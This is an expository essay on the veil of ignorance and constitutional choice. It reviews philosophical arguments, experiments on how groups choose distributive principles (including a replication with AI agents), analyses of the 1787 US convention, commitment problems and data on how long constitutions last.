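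Rawls replies that choosers who do not know their own bargaining strength cannot exploit it. Buchanan could not say this of real people, who usually know what they will have if talks fail. He defended starting from existing positions because an outsider has no authority to choose different ones. But the outsider's lack of authority does not give the tenth person a reason to regard the result as fair.

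The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection in 1973, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that nobody consulted the tenth person before adopting Rule X. The nine winners tell her that she would have accepted a one in ten risk if they had asked her in time. They may well be right, but she never agreed, so she has little reason to feel bound.

Defenders of Rawls answer that imagined consent is a method for finding out which principles people would have reason to support if they could not favour themselves, and was never supposed to bind anyone as a promise does. On this account, the tenth person should accept a rule because of those reasons, if they are good ones. Buchanan could answer more directly that he wanted actual agreement and regarded a scholar's opinion about what people would accept as a guess. His answer meets Dworkin's objection,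 but it means that most existing constitutions lack the justification he had in mind, since almost nobody alive has consented to one.

A more modest defence of the veil, which researchers can test, is that it corrects for bias. The textbook chapter *Justice* concludes that people who rely on the veil alone ignore too much of the real world, but that it helps them notice how their own concerns distort their views.

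### What groups agree on

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought that Harsanyi and Rawls had failed to agree because each was guessing what a group would decide without testing it. They reported 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, each student studied four principles for distributing income, passed a test on them and made practice choices for small sums. The group then discussed the principles and tried to agree on one by secret ballot. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select an income distribution that the group had not seen, and randomly assigned each student an income from it.

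The table shows the example that students worked through beforehand. The averages are based on 5% of people being in the top income class, 10% in the next, 50% in the middle, 25% below that and 10% at the bottom. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), who repeated the original experiment with AI systems, list these shares for it in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income | Principle that selects it |
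|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,750 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $19,150 | Highest average with a gap of at most $16,000 between top and bottom |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $19,850 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,050 | Highest floor |

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose the highest floor and ten chose the highest average alone. About three-quarters chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, the kind of compromise one would expect from Hare's argument about insurance. Groups also agreed easily. Only seven of the 83 that needed unanimity failed to reach it, all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes.

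This is stronger evidence against Rawls's prediction than against Harsanyi's. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated the highest average income as Harsanyi's choice, but he wanted the highest average utility, and a risk-averse person might maximise that by choosing a floor. The agreement was also looser than it sounds, because the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and about $19,700 in Warsaw. The level matters because a floor principle has no effect on the outcome if the floor is low enough, and is the same as Rawls's principle if the floor is as high as possible.

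The students had little at stake in the practice rounds. Each $10,000 of yearly income was worth one dollar, so the lowest incomes in distributions 1 and 4 differed by 30 cents. Frohlich and Oppenheimer raised the stakes for the group decision, and in some sessions they gave students a $40 credit to lose. But they had no groups whose members already knew their own positions when they chose, so the experiments show what people agree on when they are uncertain, but not that uncertainty caused the agreement.

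Deck and colleagues replaced the students with AI agents built on language models. Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the highest average with a floor, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups used as a baseline. Three AI groups and seven human groups failed to agree. The seven appear to be the Polish groups whose discussions ended early, so part of that difference probably comes from the time limit. The AI groups' choices changed with the model and with the language of the agents' instructions. Agents instructed in Spanish, for example, began with more varied views than those instructed in English or Mandarin and kept more of that variety. The agents also had no income to lose, and their models were very likely trained on text about Rawls. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose, and it doesn't show whether the choice is fair.

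### Fairness or insurance?

A person who supports a floor may want to protect others or only themselves. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives. A participant divided 12 units of money between two roles, a dictator and a receiver, but each unit taken from the dictator gave the receiver only half a unit. Transferring nothing left the dictator with 12 and the receiver with 0, and transferring 8 left them with 4 each.

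Some participants knew that they were the dictator. Others had an even chance of being the dictator or the recipient, with a second person in the other role. In a third version, participants faced the same even chance but nobody filled the other role, so they could only be transferring units to insure themselves. Someone with an even chance who transfers *t* units can expect to receive 6 − *t*/4. Insuring fully, by making the two payments equal, therefore cuts the expected payment from 6 to 4.

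The working-paper version, Hörisch (2008), reports results for 167 students at the University of Mannheim. On average, dictators who knew their position transferred 1.6 units, people behind the veil transferred 3.5, and people who were insuring only themselves transferred 3.1. The difference between 3.1 and 3.5 was not statistically significant when Hörisch compared all the decisions (p = 0.20), but it was when she compared each person's two choices (p = 0.04). The difference came from women, who transferred 5.0 units when another person was involved and 3.7 when they were alone, while men transferred about 2.8 and 2.7. Only 14% of participants behind the veil chose full equality, and 28% transferred nothing.

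Most of the apparent generosity in this experiment could therefore be prudence. Later studies reached different conclusions about the rest. Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, concluded from similar games that risk aversion alone could explain people's choices. *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept About Risk in Loss Contexts?* adapted Schildberg-Hörisch's design to losses and found that people, including men, chose more equal outcomes when others were affected. Heufer, Shachat and Xu, in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, controlled for each person's attitude to risk and found that some people favoured equality, some a larger total, and some did not care how others fared. If people differ in this way, removing their self-interest will not be enough to make them agree.

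### Does the veil make people more impartial?

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth in front of it. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, which would give them a five in six chance of surviving if the sixth person were pushed and a one in six chance otherwise. They were more likely than the others to approve of the push. The same exercise made people more willing to choose the greater total benefit in a medical dilemma, in a real donation to one of two charities and in a question about self-driving cars.

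The choices here have a different structure from those in experiments where the veil makes people favour the worst-off, so the results need not conflict. Everyone in the trolley case either lives or dies, so cautious and bold people both want the better odds of living. Rawls's principle gives no guidance, because the worst-off person dies either way. A shift towards saving more lives also doesn't show that the choice became fairer. Many people think it unfair to kill one person to save five, whatever that person would have said before knowing their position.

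The evidence on bias is clearer where participants have something to gain. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first. Older participants tended to oppose this, but when asked to suppose that they did not know whether they were young or old, they tended to support it. The result held in a study of 414 people and in a repeat with 1,276. However, the participants still knew their real ages and were only imagining the uncertainty, whereas Buchanan expected people to be impartial because they could not tell how a rule would affect them.

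In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the method to rules for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of unequal quality. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had. The other three members of each group were actually computer programs.

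In four of the five studies, participants who did not know their field were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 9.3. An odds ratio of 2.6, the figure in one of the two largest studies, would raise a 50% chance of choosing that principle to 72%. The effect was not significant in the remaining study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". With only 235 participants, that study might have missed a smaller effect, but the descriptions in the other studies may also have prompted people to think about fairness.

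Weidinger and colleagues concluded that fairness mattered more than risk. In their first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while answers to a questionnaire on attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison is less convincing than Schildberg-Hörisch's, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and "it was fairer" is a natural explanation for a vote to help the disadvantaged. In another study, participants behind the veil still favoured the worst-off when they knew that the other group members were programs. With nobody else to be fair to, they may have been insuring themselves or following a habit. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, and neither was the guaranteed minimum that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had preferred.

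After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the larger study without a live game, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil had no such effect on participants who had chosen the largest harvest (29% kept their principle with the veil and 33% without it). But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants could keep their principle without losing money.

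## How uncertain real rule-makers are about their own interests

Experimenters can wait until after a vote to tell participants their incomes, but delegates to a constitutional convention already know what they own, where they live and whom they represent. Any uncertainty about how a rule will affect them has to come from the rule itself or from the future in which it will apply. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that this uncertainty would usually be enough to make selfish people choose impartially, and we can check that assumption against historical records.

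### What makes a rule's effects hard to foresee

Brennan and Buchanan traced uncertainty mainly to the generality and permanence of rules. Their dairy farmer could therefore oppose a cut in milk subsidies and still support a lasting ban on interference with any price. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) extended the list and identified clauses of the US Constitution that use each device. Buchanan and Tullock had expected uncertainty to restrain the people who write a constitution, whereas Vermeule mainly asked whether a constitution could impose similar uncertainty on later legislators.

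For example, the Bill of Attainder Clauses promote generality by forbidding legislatures to punish named people or groups without a trial. A legislator who must write a criminal law for everybody runs some risk that it will be used against him or his friends.

A law's generality is not enough by itself to keep legislators uncertain about whether it will affect them, as Vermeule shows with three imaginary laws. The first would execute anyone who steals in future. The second would execute anyone who has stolen in the past. It is just as general, but legislators who have never stolen know that it cannot apply to them. The third would execute anyone named Vermeule who steals in future, at a time when only one person has that name. It applies only to future thefts, but everyone can see whom it targets. The Ex Post Facto Clauses, which ban retroactive criminal punishment, therefore serve a different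 purpose from the ban on attainders.

Article V gives constitutional amendments a long duration by making them hard to pass and so hard to undo. People who amend the Constitution must therefore expect to live with the result in circumstances they cannot predict. But Vermeule doubts that duration does much to restrain self-interest, because people can usually foresee a rule's early effects and care more about those than about later ones. Suppose a rule would bring a delegate's state $100 a year for ten years and then cost it $100 a year forever. A delegate who gave every year equal weight would reject it, but one who discounts the future by more than about 7.2% a year would accept it. At 10%, the gains are worth about $614 today and the losses only about $386. If the later effects are unknown instead of bad, even a patient delegate may decide based on the first ten years.

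Decision-makers can also escape the effect of duration by making a decision so specific that it will never apply again. Vermeule's example is *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election. The Supreme Court limited its reasoning to the circumstances of that election, so the justices did not have to worry that the same principle might later work against them.

Delaying a rule avoids the problem of early effects. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A member who may lose that election cannot tell whether he or the rival who replaces him will get the rise. His uncertainty depends on how safe his seat is. A rise of $10,000 is worth an expected $4,000 to a member with a 40% chance of returning and $9,500 to one with a 95% chance. Most senators have almost no such uncertainty,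 because only about a third of them are up for election each time.

The Emoluments Clause uses delay to guard against a different temptation, that of trading votes for jobs. If Congress creates a federal office or raises its pay during a member's term, that member cannot take the office until the term ends. A president who wants to buy a member's vote with such a job can only promise it for later, when the president may have left office or no longer need the favour.

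Random selection would create uncertainty most directly, but Vermeule found no clause in the Constitution that openly uses it. It is common elsewhere in American law, where courts draw jury pools and panels of judges by lot and regulators have given out radio frequencies by lottery. Vermeule also mentions a proposal to staff the Supreme Court with randomly chosen lower-court judges, who would select cases without knowing which judges would decide them. The framers probably knew that ancient Greek and Roman constitutions had used lotteries. Vermeule tentatively suggests that the framers avoided lotteries because they wanted reason to govern and disliked leaving anything to chance.

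A group can also reduce self-dealing by removing its members' stake in the result. In 1791, the members of the French Constituent Assembly made themselves ineligible for the first legislature under the constitution they were writing. They had less reason to give that legislature too much power because they knew they would not sit in it.

### What such rules cost

All these devices take information away from the people making decisions, and some of that information is useful. If every law took effect ten years after it passed, legislators would have little idea whom it would help. The country would also live under laws written by people who knew nothing of the past decade. Choosing regulators involves a similar tradeoff, because someone who used to work in an industry understands it better than an outsider does but still has friends there.

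Vermeule accepts this drawback but thinks it explains too little, since one could explain any set of rules by supposing that information matters more in some places than others. He wanted to explain why the Constitution applies these devices mostly to Congress. Congress cannot single out a person for punishment, but a president can pardon a particular friend, and prosecutors can wait to see who has broken a law before choosing whom to charge.

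Vermeule's own explanation is that uncertainty weakens the motive to act, because people who cannot tell whether they will gain from a project have less reason to start it. The framers thought that self-interest motivated people much more than impartial reason did. They feared that legislatures would do too much, and Alexander Hamilton wanted "energy" in the president. A rule that made officials less active was therefore an advantage in Congress and a drawback in the presidency. Vermeule presents this as an interpretation of the Constitution and does not measure how active officials are with and without such rules. The same loss of motivation could also affect the making of a constitution, since delegates who had no idea whether they would benefit from a new government might not travel to a convention to design one.

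### Disagreement about what a rule will do

Even people with no idea what position they will hold can disagree about a rule, because they may expect it to have different effects. *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice* (Vanberg and Buchanan, 1989) therefore divides a person's preference between rules into constitutional interests, which are what the person wants from a rule, and constitutional theories, which are what they believe the rule will do.

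Suppose two farmers have identical farms on the same river and both want enough water in dry years. One thinks a fixed quota for each farm will ensure this. The other thinks quotas will encourage everyone to pump their full allowance in wet years and leave the reservoir empty. They have the same interests but want opposite rules. Records from a valley that had tried quotas might help them agree, but making them less certain about their own circumstances would not, because neither is trying to gain at the other's expense.

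Vanberg and Buchanan used the distinction to reconcile two accounts of political agreement. In one, people make a contract that serves all their interests, and in the other, they try to persuade one another through dialogue. Vanberg and Buchanan thought the contract account deals mainly with interests and the dialogue account mainly with theories, so the two complement each other.

If two farmers freely accept a rule, each presumably expects to gain from it, but both may be wrong about how it will work. Unanimity is therefore a better test of their interests than of their predictions. Similarly, Brennan and Buchanan point out that a jury's verdict does not change whether the defendant committed the crime.

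Georg Vanberg argues in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2021) that debate and compromise are more likely to settle disagreements about how rules work than to settle conflicts of interest. This is plausible where people have experience of similar rules. But Voigt, in *Constitutional Economics*, considers it unrealistic to assume, as constitutional economists often have, that the people choosing a constitution know exactly what each option would do. When evidence is scarce, people can believe whatever suits them. Vermeule cites research showing that people's judgements of what is right or fair tend to favour their own interests. A delegate from a small state may sincerely believe that giving every state an equal vote protects liberty, and his listeners could not tell how much of that belief comes from his state's size.

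### Philadelphia, 1787

Some delegates to the Philadelphia convention argued much as Buchanan and Tullock would have expected. George Mason, who wanted voters instead of state legislatures to elect the House of Representatives, reminded the upper classes that within a few years their descendants would be spread among the lowest classes. He said that even selfish people with families should therefore want a system that looked after the poor. Gouverneur Morris criticised delegates for their attachment to their home states, since nobody could say whether he, let alone his children, would be living in the same state a year later. Vermeule found similar appeals throughout the convention's records.

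These speeches show that the idea was familiar, but they are weak evidence that the delegates felt uncertain. Morris was complaining because his colleagues were still voting for their own states' interests. Vermeule concludes that the appeals mostly failed. Delegates from large and small states often pursued their short-term interests, and the convention had to settle its main disputes partly by open bargaining.

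The dispute over state size shows how delegates' knowledge of their states' positions affected later choices. Delegates wanted to know how much control their states would have over the new government before they gave it power. The Great Compromise gave each state seats in the House in proportion to its population and an equal vote in the Senate. Large states were then more likely to support proposals to strengthen the House relative to the Senate, and small states were more likely to resist them. Small states did not, however, show a matching preference for strengthening the Senate.

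The bargains over slavery also involved little uncertainty. The Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred amendments to that clause until then. This resembles a delayed rule, but Vermeule explains that a delayed rule starts a waiting period whenever legislators act, while this date was fixed. When Congress voted in 1807 to abolish the trade, it knew exactly who would gain and lose. Delegates could also easily work out which states would gain from counting three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats. In *The Power of the Lower South*, Dougherty and Bakker (2014) argue that delegates from that region won more often when their interests were close to the mainstream, disputing the common belief that they succeeded as extremists. This helps to explain how the delegates won, but they knew what they stood to gain whichever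 account is right.

McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1986), in *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues*, used regression analysis to study how interests influenced delegates' votes. They modeled a delegate's vote as depending on his own economic interests and ideology and on those of the people he represented. The regression estimates how much one characteristic, such as owning public debt, changes the probability of a yes vote when the others stay the same. If delegates could not tell how a clause would affect their interests, those interests should predict their votes poorly.

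Economic interests turned out to predict delegates' votes fairly well. Vermeule summarises McGuire's later work as showing that votes at the convention were correlated with the economic interests of constituents and, less strongly, with those of the delegates themselves. The same two economists later found that delegates' own interests and ideology did predict support for the Constitution at the state ratifying conventions.

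The weaker link with personal interests at Philadelphia might mean that people can foresee a group's future better than their own. A planter could be unsure what he would own in twenty years but confident that South Carolina would depend on slave labour. But delegates also had to answer to people at home, which would produce the same result even if they knew their own prospects perfectly.

The records limit what anyone can learn from these studies. Dougherty and Heckelman (2009) explain in *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787* that the convention recorded only how each state voted, so researchers have to infer how each delegate voted. Dougherty and Heckelman's data cover 28 motions, nine of them related to slavery. Earlier studies had all used the same sixteen votes, according to *An economic interpretation of the constitutional convention of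 1787 revisited* (2007), which tested the effect of dropping absent delegates or inferring the votes again from original sources. Pope and Treier note in *Voting for a founding* that researchers had studied either individuals on a few important votes or state delegations on many more. They combined both kinds of evidence for the convention's first two months.

Voting studies also leave out the clauses that the convention agreed on easily, because when every delegate votes the same way, there are no differences for their interests to explain. This bias probably makes delegates look more certain of their interests than they were about the document as a whole.

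The delegates' interests are hard to separate from their theories of government. Blackman (2011), in *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, quotes the abstract of a study that placed each delegate on a single scale. The study found that the scale reflected support for a national government more than it reflected state factors. But delegates' positions also varied with their political experience, whether they owned slaves or private bank securities, and how far their states had met Congress's requests for money. A delegate who wanted a stronger national government may have thought that it would work better, expected to profit from it, or both.

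Interests seem to explain less of the convention's decision on how to choose a president. In an early vote, the states favoured election by the national legislature by eight to two. They later chose an electoral college by nine to two, after Gouverneur Morris had changed how his colleagues saw the options. The states' populations and economies had hardly changed between the votes. The delegates were probably less sure whom each method would favour, which left more room for argument and tactics.

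### Being unsure and being wrong

Politicians have an obvious interest in the electoral system they choose, but they may misjudge how many votes they will win. The system they choose can then look like one chosen behind a veil of uncertainty, although they reasoned quite differently.

Suppose three parties are choosing how to fill 100 seats. Under a proportional rule, each party's share of the seats equals its share of the votes. Under a bonus rule, the party with the most votes gets 40 seats outright, and all three parties share the other 60 in proportion to their votes. A party that expects a share *s* of the votes and has a chance *p* of coming first can expect 100*s* seats under the proportional rule and 60*s* + 40*p* under the bonus rule. It therefore expects more seats from the bonus rule whenever *p* is greater than *s*.

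If nobody has any idea which party is ahead, *p* and *s* are both one-third for each party, and each can expect 33 seats under either rule. But under the bonus rule, a three-way split of the vote would leave the narrow winner with about 60 seats and the others with about 20 each, so cautious parties will choose the proportional rule.

Now suppose every party is overconfident, expecting 40% of the votes and a 50% chance of coming first. Each expects 44 seats from the bonus rule and 40 from the proportional one, so all three vote for the bonus. Their expected vote shares add up to 120%, so they cannot all be right, and at least two of them are likely to regret the rule they chose.

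A party's uncertainty matters for Buchanan and Tullock's argument only if the party is aware of it, because only a party that knows it might lose has a selfish reason to protect the losers. A party that later suffers under its own electoral law may have knowingly taken a risk, or it may have wrongly felt sure of winning. A historian cannot tell which from election results alone and would need evidence of what the party believed at the time, such as private polls or the minutes of its meetings.

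Both kinds of error are easier to make in a new democracy. When Estonians wrote their constitution in 1992, the country was moving from a one-party to a multi-party system and from a planned to a market economy. The drafters had little experience from which to judge how popular each party would be.

### Measuring uncertainty from constitutional texts

The political scientists Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob used sixteen national constitutions, including Estonia's, to measure uncertainty. They published the results in *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?*, a book they edited in 2015. In the book's conclusion, Clercy (2015) describes its nine case studies as tests of propositions drawn from Buchanan and Tullock. Each case study recounts how one or more constitutions came about and then analyses their contents.

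Imbeau and Jacob used the text of constitutions to infer how uncertain their drafters were about their own interests. They assumed that powerful people are less sure of keeping political office than of keeping their wealth, and surest of keeping any standing they have as experts or religious authorities. Drafters should then find it easiest to agree on rules about political power, and should leave questions on which they know their interests to ordinary politics. On this reasoning, the more a constitution deals with political authority, the more uncertain its drafters were.

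Two students marked every passage in each constitution that gave someone the ability to do something or took it away. For each passage, they recorded whether that ability rested on authority, wealth or knowledge, whether it involved power over another person, and whether the text granted or denied it. The constitutions averaged about 565 such passages each. Imbeau and Jacob compared the two students' work and found average agreement scores from 0.82 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

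On average, 75% of the passages concerned authority, ranging from 62% in Switzerland to 85% in the United States. The share that concerned both authority and power over another person averaged 36%. It was highest in France, the United States, Germany and Belgium, and lowest in Switzerland, at 26%. Scores were higher in more democratic countries and lower in countries with longer-lasting regimes. Together, these two factors accounted for about 35% of the variation among the sixteen countries.

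The students' agreement shows that other people could repeat the count, but not that the count measures uncertainty. Constitutions create public offices and give them authority, so they would mention authority often even if every drafter knew which office he would hold. Imbeau and Jacob also predicted that constitutions would deny powers more often than grant them, but only 4% of the passages denied powers, and the two researchers set that measure aside.

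Cameroon's classification is a further problem. The text of its constitution put it in the group with high uncertainty, along with the United States, Estonia, Germany and France. But according to the book's case study, Cameroon's president tightly controlled the drafting and was fairly confident of the outcome.

The other case studies reached mixed conclusions. The chapter on Belgium finds that drafters worked behind a thick veil in both 1831 and 1993, while the chapter on Greece finds less than solid support for the idea of a veil. In Italy, the drafters of the 1948 constitution seem to have been more uncertain about regional government than about national or local government. In Germany, the occupying powers intervened so often after the Second World War that the constitution may reflect compromises with them as much as the drafters' uncertainty. Stefan Voigt's survey of earlier research,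 in the same book, concluded that the central claims about veils were unsatisfactory in theory and that both experiments and historical evidence had refuted them.

The two methods disagree most clearly about the United States. Its constitution has the highest score for references to authority, and the US case study concludes that the text reflects the general interest much more than the drafters' private interests. Yet the delegates' economic interests help predict how they voted. The votes are better evidence, despite the gaps in the records, because they show what delegates did when a particular clause was at stake.

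The choice of cases probably affects the results too, because all sixteen countries ended up with a constitution. Any conventions that failed because their members knew their interests too well to agree would be missing from the sample, so it may overstate how uncertain rule-makers usually are. Timing may also matter. Voigt notes that countries often write constitutions during crises, and doubts whether people are then calm enough to think about the long term. A crisis can make the immediate stakes obvious even as it makes the distant future harder to predict.

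This evidence suggests that rule-makers' uncertainty varies a good deal between clauses of the same constitution, though it gives no reliable figure for how uncertain they usually are. Delegates at Philadelphia could predict how the rules on representation and slavery would affect their state from little more than its population and economy. They had much less to base a prediction on when they decided how to choose a president. They were least uncertain about their interests on the questions that divided them most, where Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires them to be very uncertain.

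## Whether rules agreed early last once positions are known

A group may agree on a rule before anyone can tell who will gain from it. Once its members can tell, they need a reason other than their earlier uncertainty to keep it.

### Why a fair rule might last

An even-handed rule leaves fewer people with a grievance. If a fishing agreement gives one village 80% of the catch, the other village will support almost any change. After an even split, anyone who wants a change has to find others who are unhappy. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter, similarly argues that the rule of law should last longer where the law is more equal. But a rule with few opponents may still fail if one of them can act alone, as when it suits ninety-nine owners of small boats but not the hundredth boat owner, who also owns the harbour.

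People also make investments that depend on a rule. A village that trusts its share of a river's water will plant orchards and then fight hard to keep that share. The village upstream has no orchards to protect, and it can now demand more for the water because the trees will die without it. But few people will plant orchards under a rule they expect to change. In an article on seventeenth-century England featured in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that a rule has very different economic effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when he cannot.

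Replacing a rule is also difficult. Ginsburg (2010), in *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement*, describes people who argue intensely over whether to have a president or a parliamentary system but, once they have chosen, may all prefer the result to another round of conflict and bargaining. A dissatisfied party will leave a rule alone if negotiating a better one would hurt it more than the new rule would help. The difficulty of renegotiating protects unfair rules as much as fair ones, and it doesn't stop someone who can break a rule without negotiating a new one.

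### The commitment problem

Two countries share an undeveloped gas field that will produce 100 a year. One will have the better drilling sites and be able to take 90, leaving 10 for the other, but neither knows which country it will be. Each can expect 50 on average. If both are moderately averse to risk (*a* = 1/2 in the earlier formula), each values the gamble at only 40, so they sign a treaty that guarantees each 50.

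Then one country finds that it has the better sites. It gets 50 by keeping the treaty and 90 by breaking it. It signed because it might have been the weaker party, but it now knows that it is not, and nothing in the original agreement stops it from breaking the treaty.

This is a commitment problem because the deal helps both sides now, but one side will later gain by breaking it. If the two countries foresee this, they may not sign, because a treaty that the stronger country will break leaves each with the same gamble as before. Promises by AI companies about systems they have not yet built can have the same weakness.

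The treaty will last if breaking it costs the stronger country more than the 40 it would gain. Suppose that the weaker country can retaliate by closing its pipelines, which would leave the stronger one with *x* in every later year. Let *d* be the value the stronger country puts on income next year as a share of the same income this year. Keeping the treaty is worth 50/(1 − *d*) to it, and breaking the treaty is worth 90 + *dx*/(1 − *d*). It does at least as well by keeping the treaty when

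*d* ≥ 40/(90 − *x*).

If retaliation would cut the stronger country's income to 10, that country will comply as long as it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. If retaliation would leave it with 40, it must value next year's income at least 80% as much. If retaliation would leave it with 50 or more, it won't comply, however patient it is. Repeated dealings therefore help only if the weaker country can still do serious damage, and it may have lost that ability when their positions changed.

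A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but a constitution has no outside enforcer. Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, objects that social contract theorists usually ignore this difference. Treaties between governments generally lack an outside enforcer too, and whether AI systems could enforce agreements about AI is an open question. A high threshold for amendments, which Barbera and Jackson recommended, does not solve the problem, because the threshold is another rule that someone may ignore.

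Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and more time in office. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, use the case to explain how constitutions end, and note that few people were ready to defend a document only three years old. They contrast Brazil with Mexico, where a widely admired constitution has kept presidents to a single term.

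### Rules that enforce themselves

A rule is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that democracy is stable only when its limits on officials are self-enforcing, which depends on whether citizens can act together to resist officials who break them.

An invented example shows why that is difficult. A ruler can seize 3 units from each of two groups. A group loses 1 unit by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups resist. Each group therefore loses 1 if both resist and 3 if neither does, while a group that resists alone loses 4. A group is better off resisting if the chance that the other will resist is more than one in three. The ruler will take nothing if he expects both groups to resist and 3 from each if he expects neither to, even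 though the people and their wishes are the same in both cases.

A written constitution can help by defining what counts as a violation, which gives each group more reason to expect the other to resist one. Elkins and colleagues make this argument, but they misleadingly compare the citizens' situation to a prisoners' dilemma. In a prisoners' dilemma, a group would do best to stay at home even if everyone else resisted, so an agreed definition of a violation would not change its choice.

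The ruler can also divide the groups. Suppose he takes 6 from the first group and gives 2 to the second. The second group gains 2 by doing nothing and loses 1 by helping to stop him. Weingast argued that citizens find it hard to coordinate on their own because of asymmetries like this. The second group might still help if it expected to be the victim another time and thought that helping now would bring it help later. Uncertainty can therefore support compliance as well as agreement, but only if it continues after the rule is in force, because a group that is sure of remaining the ruler's favourite has no selfish reason to defend the other.

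Hardin thinks constitutions last because living under one usually serves people better than trying to change it. Like the philosopher David Hume, he holds that people mostly acquiesce in a constitution without having consented to it. Over time they form habits and expectations around its rules, and anyone who ignores the rules suffers even if nobody punishes them. For example, a province that held its parliamentary elections a month late would have no members in the chamber during that month.

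Suppose one constitution gives the north 60 and the south 40, another does the reverse, and having no constitution gives each 20. The south would prefer the second but will accept the first, because rejecting it alone would reduce its share from 40 to 20. But in the gas field example, the stronger country raises its share from 50 to 90 by leaving. Hardin's account explains why rules can survive much discontent, but not why a party would comply once it can do better alone.

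Being able to leave can also help enforce a rule. *Government Clubs and Constitutions* (2011) argues that private clubs have self-enforcing constitutions because clubs compete for members, people can choose a club that suits them, and someone profits when a club keeps its rules. Governments lack these features, although federalism and democracy can make them more like clubs. A weak country cannot move away from a strong neighbour the way a citizen of a federation can move to another state.

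Buchanan's argument therefore explains why people would agree to a rule under uncertainty, but not why they would keep it once they know their positions. Whether they comply depends on what they would lose by breaking it. Agreeing early may still increase that loss, because a definition of cheating that everyone accepted before there was a suspect is harder to dismiss as an excuse for attacking one. But it can do so only if the people who would have to resist a violation are still strong enough for their resistance to affect the violator.

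### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues' 2007 paper covers 792 constitutional systems that independent states adopted from 1789 to 2006. The researchers counted a constitution as having ended when a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. By 2006, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and half were expected to end by age 18. About 7% lasted less than two years. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, uses a larger set of 935 constitutions and gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

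The 2007 paper estimates how events and features of the text affect a constitution's risk of ending in a given year. Coups, defeat in war and new constitutions in neighbouring countries raised the risk. The strongest protections were a court with the power to review laws and an easy amendment procedure. A constitution that was relatively easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was relatively hard to amend. Approval by the public or by an elected convention also helped, but only in democracies. The 2009 book puts life expectancy at 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions and 69 for the most inclusive.

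Easy amendment lengthens a constitution's measured life partly by definition, because a change made by amendment does not count as an ending. South Korea, for example, has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times through amendments. A government can also ignore a constitution for decades without replacing it, so a text's long life does not prove that anyone obeyed it.

None of the predictors measures how uncertain the founders were about their own future positions. The closest is whether a country was becoming more democratic when it adopted its constitution, since politicians in a new democracy may have little idea how popular they will be. The researchers included it as a sign of public participation, and found only marginal evidence that it made constitutions last longer. *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*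 treats slow drafting as a sign of such uncertainty. Across 140 countries' most recent constitutions, longer drafting went with more guarantees of judicial independence. This fits the idea that politicians who may lose power want independent courts as insurance, but it does not show that their constitutions last.

Some of the evidence on how long constitutions last counts against the argument from uncertainty. Brennan and Buchanan expected general and permanent rules to create the most uncertainty, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, found that flexible, detailed and inclusive constitutions tend to last longer. If both are right, some of the features that encourage people to choose fair rules also make those rules less likely to last.

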